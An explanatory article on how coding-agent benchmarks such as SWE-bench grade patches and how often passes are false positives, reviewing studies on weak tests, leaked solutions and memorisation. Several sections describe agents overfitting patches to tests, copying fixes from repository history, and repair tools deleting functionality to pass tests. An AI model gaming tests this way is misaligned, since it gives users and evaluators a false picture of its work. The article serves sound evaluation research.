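# Detecting false positives, overfitting and memorisation in coding-agent benchmark results

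## How coding benchmarks grade a patch, and the ways a pass can mislead

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little or no human help until it submits a result. Coding-agent benchmarks are fixed sets of programming tasks used to compare these agents, and the best-known ones belong to a family called SWE-bench. The most often quoted result is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks on which the agent's code passes a set of automated tests. Code that passes the tests usually solves the problem, but sometimes it does not, and much research since 2024 has tried to find out how often this happens and why.

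### What a task consists of

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every past change. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can open an issue, a written report on the project's public page. Somebody then writes code to address it and submits a pull request, a proposal to add that code to the project. A maintainer (one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts) reviews the proposal, often asks for revisions, and merges or rejects it. A patch is the change itself, written as lines to delete and lines to add.

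Projects also keep tests, which are small programs that run part of the software on a known input and check the output. A careful contributor who fixes a bug adds a test for it, so the bug cannot come back unnoticed.

A simple example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The pull request that fixed the crash also added one line of test code to check that kernS returns the right expression for exactly that input.

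Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned pull requests like this one into benchmark tasks. The issue describes the problem to solve. The pull request's changes to the software are the reference solution, called the gold patch, and its changes to the tests are used to grade submissions. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

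Each task therefore comes with two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied; they check that the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and check that the fix has not broken something else.

### One grading run

The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not get the tests or the gold patch. Once it hands in its own patch, a script does the rest, in the order that Jimenez and colleagues set out:

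1. The script resets a copy of the repository to its state before the fix and installs the software in an environment that suits that version.
2. It adds the test changes from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch on top. If the patch does not fit, the script tries to repair the formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and records a result for each.
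5. It compares those results with the two lists. Every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test must pass, and a test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

There is no partial credit. A patch that fixes the bug and breaks one old test scores the same as an empty patch.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test often determines whether the bug counts as fixed. The script also runs only the test files that the original pull request touched (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*), so it can miss damage elsewhere in the software.

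A contributor originally wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, which a person would also read. The tests were not designed to judge someone else's fix without a human reader, so using them this way leads to two kinds of error. A false positive is an incorrect or incomplete patch that the benchmark counts as a success, and a false negative is a correct patch that it counts as a failure. Because false positives occur, researchers call a patch that passes the benchmark's tests "plausible" until somebody has checked it further.

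A patch can pass the developers' tests without being correct, and a correct patch can also fail them. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that writes stronger tests for SWE-bench, recognises the first problem but describes passing the tests as necessary for correctness. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a counterexample from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that a date field crashes when somebody enters an enormous year, but the test requires the software to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the same field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

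### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

The original SWE-bench had many such tasks, and its first major revision aimed to remove them. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of those screened. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

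The developers rated whether the issue was clear enough to work from and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They weren't asked to rate whether the tests would accept wrong solutions, though they could mention this in a free-text field. "Verified" therefore mostly means that people checked for false negatives. This was a reasonable choice, since OpenAI's stated worry was that SWE-bench underrated its models, but it left false positives largely unexamined.

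Verified also covers a narrow range of programming work. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that Django alone accounts for nearly half the tasks, that around 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer an hour or less, and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The fixes for those older issues could easily be in the training data of any model trained on public code since then.

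With SWE-bench Pro, the data company Scale AI tried to make a benchmark that was harder than the original SWE-bench and less likely to appear in training data. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public, 858 are kept private by Scale, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The gold patches average 107.4 changed lines across 4.1 files, against 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original. The public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which oblige people who redistribute the code to keep it open. Scale hopes AI companies will leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but anybody can still download it.

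Pro also handles false negatives differently. Human experts rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. This makes the grading fairer, but it also tells the agent a good deal about what the tests check. Deng and colleagues accept this trade-off and measure whether a model can carry out a well-described change, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one.

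Scale holds back the 858 private tasks so it can later check for overfitting to the benchmark, which happens when developers tune a model or an agent until it does better on one benchmark than on similar new tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation.

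### Five kinds of misleading pass

**Weak tests miss a wrong or partial fix.** Jimenez and colleagues describe a model's attempt to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx was formatting one kind of section wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests ran with the setting off. Without a test for that case, it would have passed. *SWE-ABS* explains that tests sometimes miss such mistakes because none of them runs the affected code, and sometimes because a test runs the code but checks it too superficially.

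**A patch can overfit, meaning that it fits the tests and little else.** This can happen even when the agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, because many agents write their own tests from the issue and revise their code until those pass. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django. An admin page displayed JSON data (a standard text format) with single quotation marks where JSON requires double ones. After revision against a test written from the issue, the patch converted the data properly, but it showed an empty placeholder whenever the data could not be converted. The benchmark's hidden test includes one such value and requires it to be printed unchanged, so the patch failed.

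Among patches that passed the agent's own tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the hidden tests, as did 58 of 176 (33.0%) written with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and these counts include only the cases in which the hidden tests were broad enough to expose the problem. If the hidden tests are as narrow as the agent's own, an overfitted patch passes both. This could easily happen in the kernS task, where the new check uses the same string quoted in the issue, so a patch that only returned the right answer for that string would pass the check.

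**The issue contains the answer.** People who report bugs often say how to fix them. To limit this, Jimenez and colleagues left out any comment posted after work on the pull request had begun, but a fix proposed in the original report stays in. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early study of the benchmark's reliability, called this solution leakage and treated it as a defect. Brand and Denain argue instead that such hints are a normal part of real bug reports, which many projects explicitly ask for. They show a SymPy issue whose text suggests a fix slightly different from the one the project merged.

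Both positions are reasonable, because each side wants the score to measure something different. A suggested fix belongs in the task if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can handle the reports that maintainers actually receive. But a pass on such a task is weak evidence that the agent can work out a fix for itself.

**The agent finds the answer in its working environment.** Jimenez and colleagues' copies of each project keep the full commit history, and resetting the files to an earlier date does not by itself erase later commits. If the agent's copy still holds them, the agent can search the history, find the change that fixed the bug and copy it.

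**The model remembers the answer from training.** One Verified task has tests that require a new parameter named "edit_only", which the issue does not specify. In its reasoning on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this to knowledge of Django's release notes. Contamination means that the tasks, their solutions or discussion of them were in the training data. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce specific content from that data, such as a gold patch, which a model trained on contaminated data may not be able to do.

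In these last three cases the patch may be correct, and may even match the gold patch line for line. It is then not a false positive, but we still can't infer the agent's ability from the pass. A broader term, spurious success, covers any pass that does not show the ability being measured, whether the patch is wrong or the answer was leaked, copied or remembered. Better tests can expose a wrong patch, but no test of the code can distinguish a correct patch the agent copied from one it worked out.

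### Correcting a score for grading errors

For wrong verdicts, at least, the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the observed pass rate, f the share of passes that are wrong, and n the share of failures that are correct. Then:

true rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)n

The first term keeps the passes that were deserved, and the second adds back the correct patches that failed. Take 100 patches with p = 0.60, f = 0.10 and n = 0.05. The true rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02, or 56%. In whole patches:

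| | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Failed the tests | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The score is off by four points, but eight verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If n were 0.15, they would cancel completely. The true rate would then be 60%, exactly as reported, even though 12 out of 100 verdicts were wrong, so an accurate score is not evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

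The formula can also be written as n + p(1 − f − n), so if two agents have the same f and n, correcting their scores shrinks the gap between them (ten points become 8.5 with the values above) but doesn't change their order. Rankings change only if the agents differ in how often their passes are wrong or their failures are right. The formula doesn't correct for copied or remembered answers, which are counted among the 54 correct passes. The share of patches that are correct is 56%, but the share that the agent worked out itself can be lower.

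Tests may reject a substantial number of correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to flag the Verified tasks whose tests demand more than the issue does. They loosened those tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. Counting all of these as correct would raise the submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high, since loosened tests can accept wrong patches. On tasks that neither model had flagged, loosening the tests let 29% of the failed patches pass. Still, for strong agents on Verified, the upward correction for wrongly rejected patches may be as large as the downward correction for wrongly accepted ones.

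The term "false positive rate" can also mislead, because studies use different denominators. The 6 false positives in the table are 10% of the passes (6 of 60), 13.6% of the wrong patches (6 of 44) and 6% of all patches (6 of 100). Statisticians normally mean the second figure. Studies of coding benchmarks often report the first, because it is natural to collect passing patches and check them. The third is the number of percentage points that false positives add to the score.

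*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the same errors in two ways. It estimates that 11.0% of plausible patches are incorrect, and that this inflates the resolve rates of the tools it studied by 6.4 percentage points on average. The two figures are consistent if the tools passed about 58% of tasks, because 11% of 58 is about 6.4. Comparing the 6.4 points from this study with an 11% error rate from another could make one benchmark look nearly twice as clean, even though the same share of passing patches was wrong in both.

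Press reports make this harder. Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model check the verdicts on a sample of SWE-bench Pro attempts. According to VentureBeat, Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Read literally, those are shares of the wrong patches and of the correct patches, and they need a different formula. With a for the share of wrong patches that pass and b for the share of correct patches that fail:

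true rate = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

An agent with an observed score of 60% would then have a true rate of about 76%. If 8.5% and 24% are instead shares of the passes and of the failures, the first formula applies and the true rate is 64.5%. If they are shares of all the patches checked, the true rate is 75.5%.

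## Comparing passing patches with the developers' fixes by hand

The most direct way to check whether a passing patch is correct is to read it. A reviewer works out what the patch and the gold patch each do to the program, then decides whether any difference matters. The method comes from automated program repair, where researchers were building bug-fixing programs long before language models could write usable code.

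### Plausible and correct patches in 2015

Three repair systems of that time, GenProg, AE and RSRepair, changed a program, ran its tests and kept any version that passed. Their developers reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs such as PHP and gzip, AE fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair fixed all 24 of the bugs it was tried on.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to the patches themselves. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it actually repaired the bug. Most of the patches failed even the easier standard:

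| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Only 12 of the 181 plausible patches were correct, which is under 7%.

The implausible patches passed because the graders were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the grader used the newly patched copy of PHP to run the script that reported the test results, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script could register as a pass.

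Most of the plausible patches were wrong for a different reason, which is that the whole patch amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making a function return early. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. These patches pass because often the only test that touches the buggy feature is the one that fails, so removing the feature makes every test pass.

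The libtiff library had a safety check against integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) that sometimes fired when it shouldn't. One test triggered this false alarm, but no test required the check to fire on a real overflow. The generated patches therefore removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run code on the machine.

Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three more elaborate systems.

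Their verdicts are unusually easy to trust because they had a failing test case for each incorrect patch. They acknowledged that judging a patch can be difficult in general, or "in some cases not even well defined", but said their own cases were clear. Patches from coding agents are seldom as easy to judge as one that deletes a security check.

### Reading the patches of coding agents

In April 2024, *AutoCodeRover*, a paper on an early coding agent, brought the practice to SWE-bench. Three runs of the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, together produced passing patches for 78 tasks. At least two members of the team read each patch, and another settled disagreements. They accepted a patch only if it behaved the same as the project developers' fix, and found an acceptable one for 51 of the 78 tasks (65.4%).

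In some of the failures they found, the person who reported the bug had suggested a preliminary patch that differed from the final one, and the model followed the suggestion. In others, the report mentioned one situation that needed handling, and the model handled only that situation, while the developers also fixed similar ones.

A larger study by outside researchers, *SWE-Bench+*, followed in October 2024. Reem Aleithan and colleagues at York University in Toronto examined SWE-agent running on GPT-4, then the best open-source entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The leaderboard files listed 286 of its patches as resolved, and the team kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed.

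Three authors then independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They checked which files and lines each had changed, read the issue and the agent's logs and transcripts, and considered what each patch was meant to do. They discussed disagreements as a group. They called a patch suspicious if the solution had appeared in the issue or its comments, or if the patch looked wrong and the tests had missed it.

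Aleithan's master's thesis of March 2025, also titled *SWE-Bench+*, presents revised labels for the same 251 patches:

| Label | Paper, October 2024 | Thesis, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution leaked | 82 (32.67%) | 84 (33.47%) |
| Incorrect fix | 32 (12.75%) | 19 (7.57%) |
| Incomplete fix | 37 (14.74%) | 33 (13.15%) |
| Wrong file or function changed | 9 (3.59%) | 10 (3.98%) |
| Correct fix | 91 (36.25%) | 105 (41.83%) |

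The "weak tests" group consists of incorrect, incomplete and misplaced fixes, and is the only group that corresponds to false positives. It fell from 31.08% of passing patches to 24.70%.

The paper divides correct fixes into those that differ from the gold patch (76) and those that are more thorough (15). It has no category for a patch that matches the gold patch without any leak. Many SWE-bench fixes are only a line or two long, so the agent probably arrived at at least some of them by itself. If the reviewers tended to label such patches as leakage, the leakage group is too large.

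Aleithan and colleagues also applied the labels to SWE-agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, whose screening had focused on false negatives. They judged 25 of the 112 patches (22.3%) incorrect or incomplete. The thesis gives a lower weak-tests count of 19 (17.0%).

### Checking the published examples

The paper illustrates each type of suspicious patch with a real case, and anyone who reads Python can check them.

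The leaked solution is in the text of SymPy issue 16669, which includes the code needed to fix the problem. The agent submitted the same fix, which passed because the tests checked only whether the code worked.

The misplaced fix comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. The developers changed _axes.py, while the agent changed cbook.py, which holds general helper functions. Aleithan and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had failed to find the bug and that the tests were too weak to reveal this. They may be right, but the file name alone doesn't show it, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place, and a repair to a helper function also repairs the code that calls it. A matching location doesn't show that a patch is correct either, since all but two of the wrong patches that AutoCodeRover's reviewers found had changed the same methods as the developers did.

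The paper's example of an incorrect fix comes from a Django request to make a collection called OrderedSet reversible. OrderedSet keeps its elements as the keys of a Python dictionary. The developers reversed the dictionary, and the agent reversed the dictionary's keys. Both produce the same output, although the paper describes the outputs as entirely different, because iterating over a Python dictionary yields its keys in either direction. Lapeyre (2018), in *reversible dict*, a message on Python's bug tracker about adding support for reversing dictionaries, printed both versions for a small dictionary, and the results are identical. A test that compares the order of the elements should therefore pass both patches.

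The incomplete fix is also from Django, which raises an error if certain code runs inside an event loop (a mechanism for running many tasks in one thread). The requested change was a setting to turn the error off. Aleithan and colleagues faulted the agent's patch for lacking two parts of the gold patch, the code that handles the absence of an event loop and the check that the loop is running.

However, *Fixed #31056 -- Allowed disabling async-unsafe check with an environment variable*, Django's record of the developers' change, shows both parts already in the old code. The developers wrapped them in a new condition, which indented them, and a patch lists a re-indented line as deleted and added again. If an agent leaves those lines alone, they won't appear in its patch, but they will still be in the program. The new condition also doesn't have to wrap everything else. In Debian's copy of a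 later Django release, the code looks for a running loop first and checks the setting only if it finds one.

So the two examples meant to show wrong code passing weak tests are probably both correct patches. Both reappear unchanged in the thesis. We can't estimate how many of the other labels are wrong from two mistakes, but authors usually pick their clearest cases as illustrations, so errors in these two are more worrying than errors in two patches drawn at random.

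### From 12.47% to 3.97%

The best-known claim in *SWE-Bench+* is that removing suspicious patches cuts SWE-agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. The arithmetic is correct for both numbers, but they start from different sets of patches.

The 286 patches marked as resolved amount to 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks, and the 91 judged correct amount to 3.97%. But the reviewers read only 251 of the 286, because the logs for the other 35 didn't confirm that all tests had passed. Nobody judged whether those 35 were correct, so the 3.97% figure includes all of them as failures.

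Elsewhere the same paper gives a corrected rate of 5.49%. This is based on the 126 patches left after subtracting the 160 suspicious ones from 286, so it counts all 35 unread patches as correct. The corrected rate therefore lies between 3.97% and 5.49%, and would be about 4.5% if the unread patches were like the rest. The like-for-like comparison uses only the 251 patches that the reviewers read, where the rate falls from 10.94% to 3.97%.

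Leaked solutions account for 3.57 points of the 8.5-percentage-point fall, weak tests for 3.40, and the unread patches for the remaining 1.53. A correction only for wrong code, which lets an agent use whatever the issue tells it, would remove just the 78 patches in the weak-tests group. That leaves 173 patches (7.54%), or 189 (8.24%) with the labels from the thesis. Both percentages are about twice the figure that people usually quote.

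The thesis counts 105 correct patches, so full correction lowers the rate from the same 12.47% to 4.58%. *Revisiting SWE-Bench* (Aleithan, 2025), a conference presentation two months after the thesis, still gave the older figures of 32.67%, 31.08% and 3.97%.

A similar mismatch affects the comparison with newer tasks. The team collected 548 tasks from after the models' training data ended and read the passing patches on those too. They compared AutoCodeRover's 3.83% on the new tasks with its 18.83% on the leaderboard. But the 3.83% counts only the 21 patches that the reviewers accepted, while the leaderboard counts every patch that passes. The paper reports 42 passing patches for this agent, which would be 7.7%. That total is uncertain, because the agent's categories add up to 46, and SWE-agent's add up to 20 against a printed total of 32. AutoCodeRover's score did fall, but partly because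 the team applied a stricter standard to the new tasks.

### Whether the answer was in the issue or in the comments

The main objection to the leakage figure is that it includes fixes that appeared only in the comments below an issue, which couldn't have helped SWE-agent. SWE-bench stores these comments in a field called hints_text. Aleithan and colleagues wrote that models receive this field along with the issue, so they counted a solution as leaked if it appeared in either place. But the benchmark's maintainers bar leaderboard entries from using the field.

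The critics are right that agents normally work without the hint text. AutoCodeRover's developers gave their agent only the issue's description and the code. *OpenHands* (2024), which describes a platform for coding agents, reports all its results without the hint text. OpenAI told the developers who screened Verified that a model would see only the main text of the issue, not the discussion under it. Researchers still follow this practice, and the prompt in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also omits the hint text.

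The objection doesn't rule out leakage, though, because some fixes are in the issue itself, which an agent sees even if it never sees the comments. The SymPy example above is one such case, and the thesis adds two from Django. In the first, a user reports that the software drops part of a database query when the query runs over several lines, and supplies two lines of code as a temporary fix. In the second, password-reset links still work after a user has changed their email address, and the report names the function to which the address should be added.

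The paper doesn't show how common such cases are, because it doesn't split its 82 leaks between issue text and comments. Martinez and Franch (2026), in a study of SWE-bench's leaderboards, repeat the 32.67% figure as though every leak were in the issue description. *Agentless* (2024), the paper on a repair tool of that name, is a better source. It classifies all 300 Lite tasks by hand, using the issue description and the gold patch. The description contained the exact patch in 4.3% of the tasks and every step of the solution in another 9.7%, for a total of 14%, or about 42 tasks.

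For comparison, Aleithan and colleagues found leaks in 18 of SWE-agent's 54 passes on Lite (33%). Both results can be right. If all 18 were among those 42 tasks, SWE-agent solved at least 43% of the tasks with a leaked solution and at most 14% of the others. That gap is plausible, since a task is easier when someone has written out the solution. Some of the 18 fixes may also have been only in the comments, or the York reviewers may have accepted vaguer hints as leaks.

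The thesis gives some reason to doubt that vaguer hints should count as leaks. It adds a category for "hint leaks", which in one experiment includes even a description of the expected behaviour, something any good bug report contains. Aleithan also built a detector that used GPT-4 to look for direct solutions and hints in both the issue and the comments. It agreed with human reviewers on 86% of Lite. When applied to the whole benchmark, it left only 707 tasks free of leaks, so more than two thirds of SWE-bench failed the filter. A definition of "hint" that broad covers most of what people normally write when they report a bug.

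A solution suggested in the issue can also mislead an agent. In 5.0% of the Lite tasks, the suggestion didn't match what the developers did. *Agentless* removed these tasks, along with those that contained the exact patch or too little information, leaving 249. The leading system's score rose slightly, from 43.0% to 45.8%, and the ranking hardly changed. Because all three groups were removed together, this comparison can't isolate the effect of leaked patches, but the leading agents' scores clearly didn't depend mainly on them.

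The most direct test is an experiment in the thesis. AutoCodeRover, now running on GPT-4o, had solved 94 tasks, 64 of which contained a solution or a hint. Aleithan's team deleted the helpful passages and ran the agent again, and it still solved 39 of the 64, or 61%. (The breakdown by type adds up to only 37.) It solved 11 of the 16 tasks whose issues had contained a direct solution. Because this relatively high rate was measured after the solutions were removed, it suggests, if anything, that the agent needed direct solutions least, although Aleithan took it as evidence that they were the most useful kind of leak.

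The 25 failures shouldn't all be attributed to the missing text, because agents often fail on a second attempt at a task they have solved. AutoCodeRover on GPT-4 solved 57 Lite tasks in one run and 78 across three runs, so a single run solved about 73% of the tasks that at least one of the three solved. If the GPT-4o version varied as much, it might have failed a quarter of the 64 tasks on a second run even with nothing deleted. Deleting the fix does make the task harder, but the edits left other useful information in place. In the database example, the shortened issue still names the faulty function and quotes the line where the bug is.

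### How reliable the reviewers are

Inspecting patches by hand can catch errors that no existing test covers, and it can show why patches are wrong as well as how many are. But the results depend on how accurately the reviewers judge the patches, and there is surprisingly little evidence about that.

*SWE-Bench+* describes how the reviewers settled disagreements but not how often they disagreed. The thesis provides an indirect measure. The change in its counts means that at least 17 of the 251 patches received a different label the second time, with a net 14 moving from suspicious to correct. The incorrect group shrank from 32 to 19, a drop of about 40%. If we treat the 251 patches as a sample of what such agents write, the 31.08% has a margin of about 6 points either way from random variation alone. Relabelling moved it by 6.4 points, so the reviewers' judgement matters at least as much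 as the sample size.

The thesis also reports a partial automated check of the reviewers' verdicts. Aleithan had GPT-4 write up to 40 extra tests for each task outside Django where the reviewers had blamed weak tests. The procedure worked for 31 of the 49 tasks, and the agent's patch failed the new tests in 6 of those 31. The check produced no failing test to support the reviewers' verdict on the other 25 patches, but they may still be wrong, because tests written by an old model can easily miss the same things as the originals.

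Reviewers can invent errors, but people can also work with a bad patch without noticing the problem. Qi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which human developers answered questions about code that GenProg had patched, to test its maintainability. The developers did well, and there is no indication that any of them noticed the patches were wrong, though nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

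The gold patch makes reviewing easier but also biases it. A reviewer who knows which patch the project merged tends to see every difference as a fault in the agent's patch. This seems to have happened in both of the mistaken Django examples, where the agent's code looked different and the reviewers concluded that it behaved differently. Even a real difference in behaviour isn't always an error. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* confirmed only 28.6% of the inspected patches as incorrect, although all of them had behaved differently from the gold patch. Aleithan and colleagues judged 15 patches more thorough than the original, which suggests that the developers' version isn't always the best one.

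Standards also differ between teams. AutoCodeRover's reviewers required patches to behave the same as the gold patch, and found no acceptable patch for 35% of the tasks their agent had passed on Lite. Aleithan's team judged 15% of SWE-agent's Lite passes incorrect or incomplete, after excluding the leaked ones. Both the agents and the rules differed, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the gap comes from each. If both teams had reviewed the same set of patches without knowing which patch was the gold one, that would have answered this.

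Reviewers' expertise also limits these comparisons. The York reviewers knew Python, but judging a change to SymPy may also require mathematics, and judging a change to Django may require knowing what its developers promised users years ago. The projects' maintainers know these things, but their decisions to merge a patch also depend on its style and how easy it is to maintain.

Comparing patches by hand also takes a lot of time. By the time of the thesis, SWE-agent 1.0 had reached 33.83% on the full benchmark, which is 776 passing patches. If three people each spend twenty minutes on every patch, that is 776 hours of work for one version of one agent, and the result may not apply to the next version. A stronger model makes fewer simple mistakes, but it also passes harder tasks, where tests can miss more and reviewers have more to understand. The percentages from 2024 therefore can't be used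 as the error rate of a current agent.

Reviewers could avoid some of these mistakes by backing their verdicts with inputs on which the patches fail, as Qi and colleagues did. This would probably have caught both Django mistakes, because a reviewer who tried to write a test that either patch failed would have found that the patch passed.

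## Running passing patches against more tests

A failing test is better evidence against a patch than a reviewer's opinion because anyone can rerun it. Several research groups have therefore kept the agents' patches as submitted, added tests, and counted how many still passed. If a patch fails the added tests, its original pass may have been a false positive, or the patch may be correct and the new tests may check for behaviour that the task didn't specify.

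### A second set of tests for student programs

The idea of running passing patches against more tests comes from automated program repair. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that researchers were building and judging patches with the same tests, which can't show whether a patch works on anything else. To check this, they needed programs with two independent sets of tests. They used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, where students had submitted many versions of six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment text. The researchers made another by running KLEE, a tool that searches for inputs that exercise each branch of a program, on the instructor's solution.

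The researchers gave 778 buggy versions to GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair). Whenever a tool produced a version that passed the instructor's tests, they ran the KLEE tests on it. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of them. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break its untested behaviour than to improve it. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much.

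Smith and colleagues also swapped the two test sets. Patches that the tools built using the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built using the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. So tests generated automatically from a reference solution can cover every branch of that solution and still miss much of what the assignment requires. Most of the newer methods also derive their tests from a reference solution, the gold patch.

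These programs were tiny (the instructor's versions have 13 to 24 lines), and the repair tools could check their work against the tests, which agents on SWE-bench can't do. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its patches against the benchmark's own tests for the fix, 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests (5.8%) broke older tests. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%). Overfitting still occurred, but it was much milder than in 2015.

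### The rest of the project's own tests

The cheapest way to get more tests is to use the ones that the project already has and SWE-bench leaves out.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* measures how many passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified fail other tests in the repository. The researchers ran every test file with the tool's patch and again with the gold patch, and looked for tests that only the gold patch passed. They repeated those tests 20 times with the gold patch to remove flaky ones, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for spaces at the ends of lines.

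| Tool | Passing patches | Failed the full test suite | Behaved differently from the gold patch on a generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| Total | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

Removing this 7.8% of passing patches lowers the tools' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average and leaves their order unchanged. In one of these patches, CodeStory changed how Django writes session data in an older format. The patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed another test, apparently because Django's existing code for reading that format couldn't decode the result.

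This is the most trustworthy of the figures from added tests. The extra tests are in files that the pull request didn't change, so developers wrote them before the gold patch existed and can't have based them on its details. The tests check behaviour that the project already relied on, but they cover only what somebody had thought to test.

### Generating tests that tell two patches apart

The right-hand column of the table comes from PatchDiff, a technique that the same researchers built to find differences that no existing test reveals. It works as follows:

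1. PatchDiff skips any patch whose code is identical to the gold patch.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch applied and traces the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code. The first function in a chain that isn't itself part of a test becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each target, it shows GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model writes ten versions and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail with both patches.
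4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. A test counts only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

Testing only the functions that the developers' tests already call makes any difference found more likely to matter, because developers usually have definite expectations about those functions.

One difference came from the algebra library SymPy, which raises an error if a point has imaginary coordinates. When automatic evaluation was off, it raised the same error for ordinary points. CodeStory's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff then generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate and evaluation off. The gold patch still raises the error, but CodeStory's patch accepts the point. Running the test reveals the mistake, whereas a reviewer with only the two patches would have to look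 up how SymPy checks whether a number is imaginary.

The researchers drew 77 of the 260 patches at random and examined each one using the issue, the code and all the test results. They found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly incorrect and 4 were certainly correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 (66.2%) because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the patches differed.

A typical uncertain case comes from Matplotlib, the plotting library, which crashed when users saved certain figures to a file. The tool's patch drops the figure's link to its drawing surface before saving and leaves the link empty after loading. With the gold patch, the link still works after loading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so either patch could be acceptable.

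Half of the 22 incorrect patches met the request but broke something else, as in the SymPy example, and only 6 were partial fixes. Across all 77 patches, the tools more often changed something the developers left alone (27.3%) than left out something the developers changed (5.2%). By contrast, AutoCodeRover's reviewers described fixes that did too little.

### From 29.6% to 11%

The full suite and PatchDiff caught many of the same patches, so adding their shares of incorrect patches would count some patches twice. If 28.6% of the 260 divergent patches are incorrect, that makes about 74. PatchDiff had also flagged 45 of the 68 patches that failed the full suite. Adding the other 23 gives a total of about 97 incorrect patches out of 877, or 11% of passing patches.

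The three tools attempted 1,500 tasks in total, so 97 wrong patches inflate their resolve rates by about 6.5 percentage points on average. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives 6.2 points in its abstract and 6.4 in its main text, and the counts fit the higher figure better.

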